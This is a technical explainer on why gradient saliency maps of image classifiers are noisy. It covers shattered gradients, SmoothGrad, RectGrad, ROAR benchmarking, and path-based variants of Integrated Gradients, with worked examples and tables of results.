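The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from the input to the output, each passing through one unit per layer. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are on, and zero otherwise. When the weights are random with mean zero, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the covariance between the gradients at two inputs depends only on how many paths are active for both.

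Suppose each of $L$ layers has $N$ units and the weights have variance $2/N$, a common choice that keeps the size of the gradient steady from layer to layer. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as if coin flips decided. Each input then has $(N/2)^L$ active paths, each with variance $(2/N)^L$, so the gradient has variance 1. The two inputs share $(N/4)^L$ active paths, and the correlation between their gradients is

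$$\left(\frac{N}{4}\right)^{L}\left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{L} = \frac{1}{2^{L}} .$$

That is about 0.001 for 10 layers and less than one in ten million for 24.

This result doesn't depend on the distance between the inputs, because it assumes that their on/off patterns agree only by chance. The patterns of nearly identical images agree much more than that, but the same counting applies. If a fraction $q$ of the units that are on for one image are also on for the other, the correlation is $q^L$. With $q = 0.98$ in every layer, it is 0.62 after 24 layers and 0.36 after 50. The gradients diverge even when only a few units switch in each layer, because a path is lost if any of its units switches off.

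In a residual network, the shortcut around a layer stays open for every input. Without further adjustments, the correlation still falls exponentially, but as $(3/4)^L$. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to mean zero and variance one over a batch of images, slows the decay to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$ because it shrinks what each later layer adds relative to the shortcut's contribution. For a 100-layer residual network, the correlation is then 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each layer's output by 0.1 before adding it. In plain networks, batch normalisation has the opposite effect because it makes units switch more often. Most units in the fiftieth layer are on for about half the inputs when it is used, rather than on for every input or off for every input.

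Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on batches of 256 photographs from CIFAR-10. In the plain networks, the correlations between the photographs' gradients quickly disappeared with depth, while the 50-layer residual network kept a visible pattern. Because the photographs were all different, the test doesn't measure how gradients change between near-copies of one image. The theory and gradient measurements also cover only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering.

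### From variation across inputs to speckle across pixels

Shattering is an extreme form of instability in which the derivative for a single pixel changes even though the image barely does. Speckle is a separate property, and in general neither implies the other.

For convolutional networks there is a way to connect the two. Suppose the logit doesn't change when the whole image moves by one pixel. Write $Tx$ for the shifted image, with $(Tx)_i = x_{i+1}$. Differentiating $f(Tx) = f(x)$ with respect to $x_{i+1}$ gives

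$$g_{i+1}(x) = g_i(Tx) .$$

The difference between two neighbouring scores in one map therefore exactly equals the difference in a single pixel's score between the image and its shifted copy. If gradients change abruptly under a one-pixel shift, the map must be speckled. Real classifiers satisfy the condition only roughly, because of image borders, fully connected layers, and pooling layers with steps of two or more pixels. A one-pixel shift can also greatly change the values near a sharp edge, even though the picture looks the same. The argument makes the link plausible, but the experiments on untrained networks don't test it.

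*SmoothGrad* contains some evidence from a trained classifier. Smilkov and colleagues took one image, added a random perturbation too small to see, and plotted the derivative for a single pixel along the line between the two versions. The classifier labelled every image on the line correctly, yet the red, green and blue derivatives all fluctuated strongly compared with the largest entry in the gradient. The plot again shows variation across inputs, and only for one pixel of one image. Smilkov and colleagues call their explanation of noisy maps a conjecture and say the sharpening they observe might have other causes.

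### The SmoothGrad algorithm

If the gradient fluctuates around a more stable value, averaging it over many similar images should recover that value. SmoothGrad does this in four steps:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of copies $n$.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of the image.
3. Compute the raw gradient of the same logit at the noisy image.
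4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $n$ maps, and average them.

As a formula,

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I) .$$

Smilkov and colleagues express $\sigma$ as a share of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. On an Inception v3 network, levels of 10% to 20% reduced noise in the maps while keeping the structure of the image, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, which require 50 backward passes. Any other gradient method, including IG, can replace the raw gradient in step 3. A Gaussian blur of the finished map instead averages neighbouring positions in a single map, so it needs only one backward pass if the method is IxG.

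Smilkov and colleagues judged all the maps by eye. Across 200 random images, they found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than those from raw gradients or IG. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background, and they could not explain why. Training the network on noisy images also gave cleaner maps, and combining this training with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest.

### The gradient of an averaged model

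As the number of copies grows, the SmoothGrad map approaches the exact gradient of a different function. Define the averaged model as the mean logit over noisy copies of the image,

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \int f(x+\varepsilon)\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon ,$$

where $p$ is the density of the Gaussian noise. Since $p$ doesn't depend on $x$, the derivative can move inside the integral:

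$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \int \nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \mathbb E\big[\hat g(x)\big] .$$

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that averaging the gradients of $f$ over noisy inputs is equivalent to taking the gradient of $f_\sigma$, the average of $f$'s outputs over those inputs. The kinks of a ReLU network don't affect this equivalence, because the noise lands exactly on one with probability zero. SmoothGrad would therefore exactly describe a classifier that added noise to its input and averaged its outputs. Most classifiers don't do that, so how well the map describes the original network depends on how close $f_\sigma$ is to $f$, as with any surrogate.

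The averaged model has no kinks, so its gradient can't jump. If the logit never changes by more than $G$ per unit of distance in pixel space, the gradient of $f_\sigma$ changes by at most $G/\sigma$ per unit. The expected map is therefore Lipschitz, unlike the raw gradient.

In the two-pixel network $f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a-b)$, with $a = 0.5$, raising $b$ from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the raw gradient from (2, −1) to (0, 0) because the ReLU turns off. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each pixel, the ReLU is on for 52% of the noisy copies of the first image and 48% of those of the second. The expected SmoothGrad maps are therefore nearly the same, at (1.04, −0.52) and (0.96, −0.48).

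The two pixels in each map still have opposite signs, with scores in the ratio of 2 to −1, so SmoothGrad has removed the instability here without changing the contrast between neighbours. It can only remove speckle that varies between noisy copies of the image. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad changes nothing, however speckled the map is.

### Irrelevant features that reach the output

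Kim and colleagues argue that the noise comes mainly from the network's failure to filter out irrelevant features, not from fluctuating gradients. A pixel can have a nonzero gradient only if every layer has at least one active unit connected to it, so a nonzero gradient on the background means that some response to the background has passed through every layer. They tried to show this by adding a random patch to the corner of each training image and by switching off activations on the object or the background.

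They also inspected the arrays inside a CIFAR-10 network and found that its filters seemed to respond to the background about as readily as to the object, although they did not count how often this happened. They then displayed the gradient at successive layers of an Inception v4 network, from the output down to the pixels. The gradient on the background was small in the upper layers and grew in the lower ones. This agrees with the LRP experiments, in which maps localised worse when positive and negative contributions could multiply from layer to layer.

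Their remedy, RectGrad, changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation sends the gradient through every ReLU that is on. RectGrad sends it through only if the unit also makes a large positive contribution to the output:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \begin{cases} R_i^{(l+1)} & \text{if } a_i^{(l)} R_i^{(l+1)} > \tau ,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $R_i^{(l+1)}$ is the gradient that reaches it from the layer above. For four units with activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and gradients 1, 10, −100 and 1000, the products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If the threshold lets only one unit through, RectGrad selects the second, which has the largest product. A rule based only on activations would select the first unit, and a rule based only on gradients would select the fourth, even though its activation is 0. At the input layer, RectGrad multiplies the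 result by the pixel values and usually discards negative scores.

Kim and colleagues set $\tau$ separately in each layer, normally at the 98th percentile of the products, so only the top 2% of units pass anything on. For images of a cabbage butterfly, a percentile between 80 and 90 left the butterfly visible along with nearby flowers or grass. Above 95, mainly the spots on its wings remained. On CIFAR-10, RectGrad assigned less attribution to the background than the other methods and had the lowest total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Both results are almost inevitable when 98% of the units in every layer are blocked. RectGrad also discards negative contributions, as the best-localising LRP rules do, and its result is no longer the derivative of the logit.

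The two explanations are compatible, since Kim and colleagues explain why the background has any gradient at all, and Smilkov and colleagues explain why that gradient might change between nearly identical images. Averaging should remove the part of the background score that fluctuates around zero and leave any part that is constant. In a repeat of the corner-patch experiment, SmoothGrad still put a noticeable amount of score on the patch, which suggests that some of that score is constant. This evidence isn't conclusive, because averaging 50 independent fluctuations around zero still leaves about a seventh of their original size.

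### Removing pixels and retraining

A cleaner map could still highlight the wrong pixels. One test is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far accuracy falls, but a classifier may fail on these images only because it has never seen images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that deleting a random 90% of the pixels cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on images with the same share of pixels missing, it reached 63.53%.

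Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, fills the gaps with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch. The better the ranking, the lower the new network's accuracy should be. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and share of deleted pixels. SmoothGrad averaged 15 copies. They also tested SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad, which scores a pixel by the variance of its gradient across the noisy copies. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after deleting 90% of the pixels from two datasets, one of birds and one of food:

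| Ranking used to delete pixels | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels deleted | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Raw gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| IG | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad with IG | 64.54 | 82.90 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Raw gradients and IG do worse than random deletion, and SmoothGrad does worse still. Read literally, this result means that the 90% of pixels SmoothGrad ranks highest contain almost nothing needed for classification.

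Hooker and colleagues rank pixels by signed score, so the 10% left in the picture are those with the most negative gradients. When they instead kept only the top 10% on Birdsnap, accuracy was 64.64%. Either the most positive or the most negative tenth is therefore enough for nearly full accuracy, while a random tenth gives about 38%, as expected if SmoothGrad concentrates large scores of both signs on the bird. The usual SmoothGrad picture shows absolute values, so it would highlight both groups. Hooker and colleagues also found that squaring the raw gradient, IG and guided backpropagation maps, which ranks pixels by absolute value, made each slightly better than random. The result is evidence against reading a signed score as importance, but much weaker evidence against absolute-value maps.

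The success of VarGrad is harder to square with the idea behind SmoothGrad. The mean of a squared quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance,

$$\mathbb E[g_i^2] = \big(\mathbb E[g_i]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g_i) ,$$

and Hooker and colleagues observed that the first term is often small, which makes SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad nearly the same method. Both score a pixel by how much its gradient fluctuates. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that these fluctuations were essentially meaningless, yet their size seems to be a good guide to where the object is.

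Part of that success may come from the benchmark. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to delete whole objects, while the other methods delete scattered pixels, whose values a new network can often guess from their neighbours. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps, which is a serious problem when comparing smoothed and unsmoothed maps. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, warns that the test can fail when features are correlated and a few of them are enough to get the right answer. ROAR also trains a new network on the altered images, so it measures how much information about the class is left in them, which need not be the information the original network used.

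Kim and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and compared the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. RectGrad scored 0.5385, IxG 0.5408, SmoothGrad 0.5536 and a random ranking 0.5562. These differences are small, given only three networks per setting. RectGrad had a clearer lead in the reverse test, in which they kept the highest-scoring pixels. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that RectGrad performed much like guided backpropagation, an older method of which RectGrad is a stricter version, and that Grad-CAM did significantly better.

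### Predicting the effect of a change

Infidelity, the measure that Yeh and colleagues propose, avoids retraining. It treats a map $\phi(x)$ as a prediction of how the logit will respond when some change $I$ is subtracted from the image, and takes the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb E_{I}\Big[\big(I^{T}\phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big] .$$

The result depends on which changes the tester chooses. The raw gradient is the best possible map for changes to one pixel at a time that shrink towards zero, but smoothing can help for larger changes.

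Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two features whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow bands. At (20, 11.9), the function equals 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), which implies that the second feature has no effect. But raising that feature to 15.9 increases the function to 18. A gradient averaged over a wide area is close to (0.5, 0.5) and correctly predicts this rise of 2. The raw gradient is more accurate for a small change. If the second feature rises only to 11.95, the function stays at 16, as the raw gradient predicts, while the averaged gradient predicts a slight increase.

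They also prove a bound on the infidelity of a smoothed map $\phi_k$:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_k, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\;\overline{\mathrm{INFD}} ,$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{INFD}}$ is the original map's average infidelity around $x$. $C_1$ is small when the model's response to a change varies little from one nearby image to the next, compared with the map's errors. $C_2$ is at most 1 and is small when the errors at nearby images have opposite signs and cancel. Smoothing is sure to help only if the fraction is below 1. The theorem allows $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, but the denominator is positive only when $C_1$ is below ¼, so the bound is useful for a narrower set of cases than that condition suggests.

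In their experiments, they averaged 200 copies with uniform rather than Gaussian noise. They also measured sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the image changes by a small amount. On handwritten digits, smoothing the raw gradient cut its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 and its sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23. On ImageNet photographs, where they multiplied the maps by the input and removed square patches, smoothing made the maps much more stable, cutting sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59, but barely changed infidelity, which fell from 0.25 to 0.24. A map optimised for that test reached an infidelity of 0.04.

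Too much noise can make a map less faithful. When Yeh and colleagues increased the radius of the noise from 0.1 to 2.0 on the digits, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. A map that was the same for every image would have zero sensitivity but explain nothing. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) likewise warns that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce their faithfulness.

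A small human study gives little support to SmoothGrad as an explanation. Sixteen participants judged whether a model was relying on a picture or on the caption beside it. They were right 47% of the time with raw gradients, 50% with SmoothGrad, and 88% with the map that minimised infidelity for changes to the whole picture or the whole caption. That map had an advantage because it was computed with the two regions already specified.

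### A noise level for each pixel

SmoothGrad uses one noise level for the whole image, which pushes dark and bright pixels out of the valid range. If a pixel is at 10% of full brightness and the noise level is 20%, about 31% of its noisy values fall below zero brightness. At the same noise level, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* that an average of 12.62% of pixel values were out of range across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and that every photograph was affected.

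Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel value $x_i$ its own noise level, based on its distance from the nearer end of the range:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min(|x_i - x_{\min}|,\; |x_i - x_{\max}|)}{\sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{erfinv}\big(\tfrac{1+c}{2}\big)} ,$$

where erfinv is the inverse of the error function and $c$ is a confidence level. At the recommended $c = 0.95$, the denominator is about 2.24, so no more than 2.5% of the noisy values for any pixel fall outside the range. A mid-grey pixel gets a noise level of 22%, slightly more than under SmoothGrad, and a pure black or white one gets none.

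Zhou and colleagues define the "inherent noise" of SmoothGrad as the share of out-of-range values. Gradients at impossible images may well be misleading, but this share doesn't measure how much speckle they cause. AdaptGrad's example maps look cleaner and show finer detail, but the method also changes what the map describes. Because the noise level depends on the image, each image has its own averaged model, and there is no longer a single function $f_\sigma$ whose gradient gives all the maps.

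### Averaging maps whose features have moved

SmoothGrad works best if noise changes the size of the scores but not their positions. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, argue that noise also moves features around the map. A max-pooling layer sends the whole gradient to the largest value in each window. If two neighbouring values in the same window are 5.0 and 4.9, a little noise can reverse their order and move the gradient from one position to the other. In a transformer, noise can change which patches exchange information, with a similar effect. Averaging the shifted copies of a feature pixel by pixel then blurs it.

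WassersteinGrad replaces the pixelwise average with a Wasserstein barycentre. It first scales the absolute values of each noisy map to sum to 1, so that each map becomes a distribution of mass over the image. The barycentre is the distribution that needs the least transport, on average, to match each noisy map, where transport is the mass moved multiplied by the square of the distance it moves. If one map has a single spike at position 10 and another has one at position 14, their pixelwise average has two spikes of half the height, at 10 and 14, while their barycentre has one spike at 12. In practice the method uses an approximation that is faster to compute and slightly blurs the result.

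Essafouri and colleagues developed the method for weather forecasting, where storms and fronts move. In one example, noise that changed the forecast by only about 1% visibly shifted the attribution. They report that the method consistently outperformed other gradient methods in faithfulness, robustness and sparsity, all on regional weather data.

For photographs, the barycentre can put scores where none of the individual maps had any, which SmoothGrad's ordinary average can't do. If half the noisy maps highlight a gazelle's left horn and half its right horn, the average marks both horns, but the barycentre could mark the forehead between them. Taking absolute values also removes the signs before the maps are combined, so opposite scores can no longer cancel.

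## Noise that Integrated Gradients collects along its path

Integrated Gradients (IG) averages gradients over faded copies of an image, from the black baseline up to the original, whereas SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies. Even with 200 copies, the fluctuations in IG's gradients often don't cancel, because gradients at different points along this path resemble each other.

Treat the noise in one pixel's gradient as random, with variance $s^2$ at each of $M$ points on the line and correlation $\rho$ between any two of them. The variance of the average is then

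$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

If $\rho = 0$, averaging 200 gradients shrinks the noise to 7% of its original size. If $\rho = 0.3$, the noise only shrinks to 55%, and adding more points makes almost no difference.

### Large gradients where the output barely changes

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, looked for the source of the scatter in the path itself. For one photograph, they compared the size of the gradient with the rate at which the output changes along the line, which is

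$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big) = \sum_i g_i\,(x_i - x'_i) .$$

From $\alpha = 0.3$ to the end of the path, this sum was close to zero, but the gradient stayed large. The individual terms were therefore large, and the positive ones cancelled the negative ones. IG adds each term to its own pixel's score, so over the last 70% of the path it kept adding positive and negative values to the map while the output hardly changed.

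These scores might still cancel along the path if a pixel's gradient kept changing sign. To check this, Kapishnikov and colleagues used a photograph of a house finch and measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at three points on the path and those at all the others. The gradients tended to correlate, so a background pixel with a positive score at one step was likely to get another at the next. Each measurement comes from a single photograph, so the two illustrate the mechanism but don't establish how common it is.

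The affected pixels influence the output, but their effects offset each other along this particular line. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe these pixels as contributing nothing to the output, which can't be literally true because IG gives no score to pixels without influence.

### How Guided IG chooses its path

IG is one of many path methods. For any continuous path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input, the score of pixel value $i$ is

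$$A_i(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

The proof of completeness uses only the chain rule, so it works for all of these paths. A different path can change every score in the map, but not their total.

Kapishnikov and colleagues would ideally choose the path that minimises

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \int_0^1 \left| \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha} \right| d\alpha ,$$

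the sum of all contributions with their signs removed. This quantity is at least as large as the change in the output, and anything above that is contributions that cancel each other. Finding the true minimum would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Guided IG uses a greedy rule:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixel values that have not yet reached their final level, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
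3. Move those towards their final level and leave the rest where they are.
4. Compute the gradient at the new image and repeat until it matches the input.

A pixel with a steep gradient therefore moves late, by which time its gradient may have become smaller.

### A two-pixel path by hand

Consider the network

$$f(a,b) = a + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+0.1) - 0.3 ,$$

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so the ReLU is on throughout and the gradient is always (4, −3). The IG scores are 4 for $a$ and −3 for $b$. They add up to 1, but $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ is 7.

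Guided IG starts from the same gradient and moves $b$ first, because its gradient component is smaller in magnitude (3 versus 4). When $b$ reaches 0.1, the ReLU switches off and the gradient becomes (1, 0), so the score for $b$ stays at −0.3 as $b$ moves on to 1. Then $a$ moves. The slope along $a$ is 1 until $a$ reaches 0.9, where the ReLU switches back on, and 4 from there to the end, which gives $0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3$. The Guided IG scores are 1.3 and −0.3, which also add up to 1, and $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ falls to 1.6.

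The second map looks much cleaner, but it isn't clearly more accurate. IG's score of −3 matches the effect of removing $b$ from the finished image, which raises the output from 1 to 4. The Guided IG score matches the effect of adding $b$ to the blank baseline, which lowers the output from 0 to −0.3. Kapishnikov and colleagues define the correct score as an average over all possible paths. Averaging over the two orders in which the pixels could switch on gives 2.65 and −1.65, and both methods miss these by 1.35.

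A greedy path can also move far from the straight line, into images unlike any the network was trained on. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this with anchors, evenly spaced points on the straight line that the path must pass through. In the example, one anchor at (0.5, 0.5) changes the scores to 1.6 and −0.6. With nine anchors, $b$ never gets far enough ahead of the other input to switch off the ReLU, so the result is the IG map again.

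### How much Guided IG improves the maps

One test in the Guided IG paper uses closed paths, which run from a photograph through two random points and back. Reversing a loop flips the sign of every pixel's score, so each pixel's average over all loops is zero. On 10,000 loops from 200 ImageNet photographs, Guided IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than IG's, depending on the network. However, any method that gives small scores does well on a test whose correct answer is zero, and Guided IG selects pixels so that their contributions are small.

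The main test uses regions that people marked around the object. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a random pixel inside the region scores higher than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The first three columns show networks that were each tested on about 4,000 ImageNet photographs. Open Images is another photograph collection, and the retina images come from a model that diagnoses diabetic eye disease. All path methods start from a black image.

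| Map | MobileNet | Inception | ResNet | Open Images | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.611 | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.629 | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG | 0.705 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| SmoothGrad with IG | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.781 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| SmoothGrad with Guided IG | 0.745 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.649 | 0.632 |
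| Grad-CAM | 0.776 | 0.761 | 0.755 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

Guided IG is better than IG on all the photographs, but an edge detector that ignores the network comes close to IG on ImageNet and beats IG on Open Images. On the retina images, Guided IG without anchors falls below the edge detector. That sample has only 165 images, but the drop from 0.833 to 0.619 is large, and adding anchors reverses it.

A map can match a human outline without showing what the model relied on, so Kapishnikov and colleagues also used the Softmax Information Curve. This test starts from a blurred copy of the image, restores the pixels from the highest score down, and plots the class's probability against the amount of information in the partly restored image. A larger area under the curve means the network recognises the class from less information. On Inception, the area was 0.499 for IG, 0.516 for Guided IG and 0.546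 for Guided IG with 20 anchors. On Open Images, Guided IG without anchors did worse than IG, at 0.634 against 0.694. The gains are smaller and less consistent than those on the human outlines.

Guided IG needs about as many gradients as IG, but a program has to compute them one after another because each depends on the image from the previous step, while IG's 200 gradients for an image can be computed in parallel. Guided IG's rule for choosing pixels may also make its maps fragile. In *Strengthening Interpretability*, Singhi and Kumari (2024) found that Guided IG produced starkly different maps for the same image on a GPU and a CPU, and that JPEG compression changed its maps more than IG's. A likely reason is that a rounding error can change which pixels rank in the lowest 10%, which affects every later step.

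### Blurring the image along the path

Blur Integrated Gradients, from Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replaces fading with blurring. The path begins at a copy of the photograph so blurred that nothing is recognisable, and it ends at the sharp original. If $L_\alpha$ is the image after a Gaussian blur of scale $\alpha$, then

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial f(L_\alpha)}{\partial L_{\alpha,i}}\,\frac{\partial L_{\alpha,i}}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

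The blur applies to the network's input images, and nothing averages neighbouring scores in the resulting attribution map. A Gaussian blur of the finished map averages those scores and leaves the input images unchanged.

Xu and colleagues argue that images along a path should only lose information as they move away from the photograph. A path from a baseline of random noise adds spots that aren't in the photograph, and the network may respond to them. In their example, such a baseline leaves scattered artefacts in the IG map of a starfish. Gaussian blurring never strengthens a local peak or dip in brightness, and under a few further conditions the Gaussian is the only symmetric kernel that guarantees this at every scale. However, this argument is about the images, and the network's gradient can still be speckled when the image is smooth.

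To test whether the blurred images are more natural, Xu and colleagues recorded the last wrong label the network gave before it settled on the right one. For lemons, the most common such label was "ping-pong ball" on the blur path and "jackfruit" on the IG path. Over 100 classes, the average distance between the wrong and right labels in WordNet, a tree of related concepts, was modestly shorter for blurring (8.59) than for IG from random noise (9.17).

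The way the path changes also gives the map a bias. Gaussian blurring follows the diffusion equation,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha} = \frac{1}{4}\nabla^2 L ,$$

so each gradient gets multiplied by the curvature of the brightness at that pixel. This is large near edges and almost zero in flat areas. A noisy gradient over clear sky adds little to the map, but neither does a meaningful gradient over the plain flank of a gazelle. Xu and colleagues observe that Blur IG favours shape where IG favours colour.

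Blur IG still satisfies completeness, meaning the scores add up to the output for the photograph minus the output for the blurred copy. It requires choosing a maximum blur instead of a baseline colour. On 9,684 ImageNet photographs, Blur IG reached an AUC of 0.738, compared with 0.710 for IG from black and 0.729 for IG averaged over black and white baselines. It needs one gradient per step, like IG, plus the blurring. Singhi and Kumari found that the image barely changes for most of the path and sharpens mainly in the last 10% of the steps, so many of those gradients have little effect on the result.

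### Keeping only the direction of the gradient

The two methods above change the path. Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), from Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, keeps any given path and changes how each step distributes its score. A step from $x_j$ to $x_{j+1}$ has one component along the gradient $g$ and another at right angles to it. To a first approximation, only the component along the gradient changes the output. Yang and colleagues call the other one the noise direction and leave it out. Pixel $i$ then gets

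$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_k g_k^2}\,\big(f(x_{j+1}) - f(x_j)\big) .$$

The fractions add up to 1, so completeness holds exactly at every step, however few there are. But IDGI does not satisfy linearity, which requires the map for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their maps.

Squaring the gradients also removes their signs, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient gets a positive score whenever the output rises. In the two-pixel network, the gradient on the straight line is (4, −3), so IDGI gives $a$ a score of 16/25 and $b$ a score of 9/25. Removing $b$ would raise the output from 1 to 4, so IG's score of −3 for $b$, though large, has the correct sign, and IDGI's does not.

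Yang and colleagues tested IDGI with IG, Guided IG and Blur IG on 11 ImageNet classifiers. One of their measures was the insertion score. To compute it, they started with a black image, restored the highest-scoring pixels 5% at a time and took the area under the curve of the class's probability. IDGI raised the insertion score for every combination of method and classifier. On InceptionV3, the score rose from 0.348 to 0.478 for IG, from 0.368 to 0.460 for Guided IG and from 0.305 to 0.446 for Blur IG.

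Singhi and Kumari repeated the insertion and information-curve tests on ten of these classifiers and mostly found the same direction of change. But IDGI slightly lowered the insertion score on MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2 when used with Blur IG, and lowered two information-curve scores on ResNet152V2 when used with IG. All four networks have residual connections, though Singhi and Kumari could not explain why that would matter. The repeat supports the ranking better than the absolute scores, which differ widely between the two studies. For example, IG's insertion score on InceptionV3 was 0.135 in the repeat, less than half the original figure.

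The IDGI paper also notes that its formula relies on a first-order Taylor approximation, which is accurate only for small steps. On InceptionV3, going from 8 to 128 steps raised the insertion score by 0.024 for plain IG and by 0.224 with IDGI. A step of IDGI takes hardly more computation than a step of IG, since the network computes the output anyway, but taking fewer steps to save time worsens IDGI's results more than IG's.

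### Coarse structure first

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, build the path from a singular value decomposition. For each colour channel, this writes the difference between input and baseline as a sum of simple patterns,

$$x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 ,$$

where each $u_i v_i^{T}$ is a column of values multiplied by a row of values. The patterns with large $\sigma_i$ usually contain the broad layout of a photograph, and those with small $\sigma_i$ contain texture and fine detail. IG fades in all of them at the same rate. Spectral IG starts pattern $i$ at

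$$s_i = (1-\omega)\left(1-\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

and completes it at $s_i+\omega$, with $\omega = 0.4$. The strongest pattern fades in between 0 and 0.4 of the way along the path, one half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest between 0.6 and 1. Setting $\omega$ to 1 gives IG.

Completeness still holds because the path still runs from the baseline to the input. The average time per image rose from 1.05 to 1.21 seconds.

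Their main measure, DiffID, subtracts a deletion score from an insertion score, so higher is better. These are the results on ImageNet:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IxG | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 |
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

On ResNet18, however, Blur IG did better than Spectral IG on both a set of pet photographs and a set of flower photographs. Kim, Lee and colleagues prove that the leading patterns give the best approximation possible with that number of patterns. They caution that this theorem justifies the construction of the path but doesn't establish that the map is faithful.

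Kim, Lee and colleagues' own comparisons cast some doubt on whether coarse structure has to come first. When they replaced the singular patterns with cosine waves, which order an image by frequency, the mean DiffID over three datasets and three networks fell from 0.405 to 0.273. The corresponding average for IG is 0.288, so a path ordered by frequency did no better than the straight line. They conclude that the gain comes from fitting the patterns to each image.

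### Noise from the path and noise in each gradient

Changing the baseline gives a rough idea of how much noise the usual IG path adds. On ResNet18, Kim, Lee and colleagues raised IG's DiffID from 0.156 to 0.304 by starting the straight line at a blurred copy of the photograph instead of at black. Spectral IG, which follows a more elaborate path, scored only slightly higher from the same blurred copy, at 0.314. Much of IG's disadvantage on this measure therefore comes from the dark images along its usual path.

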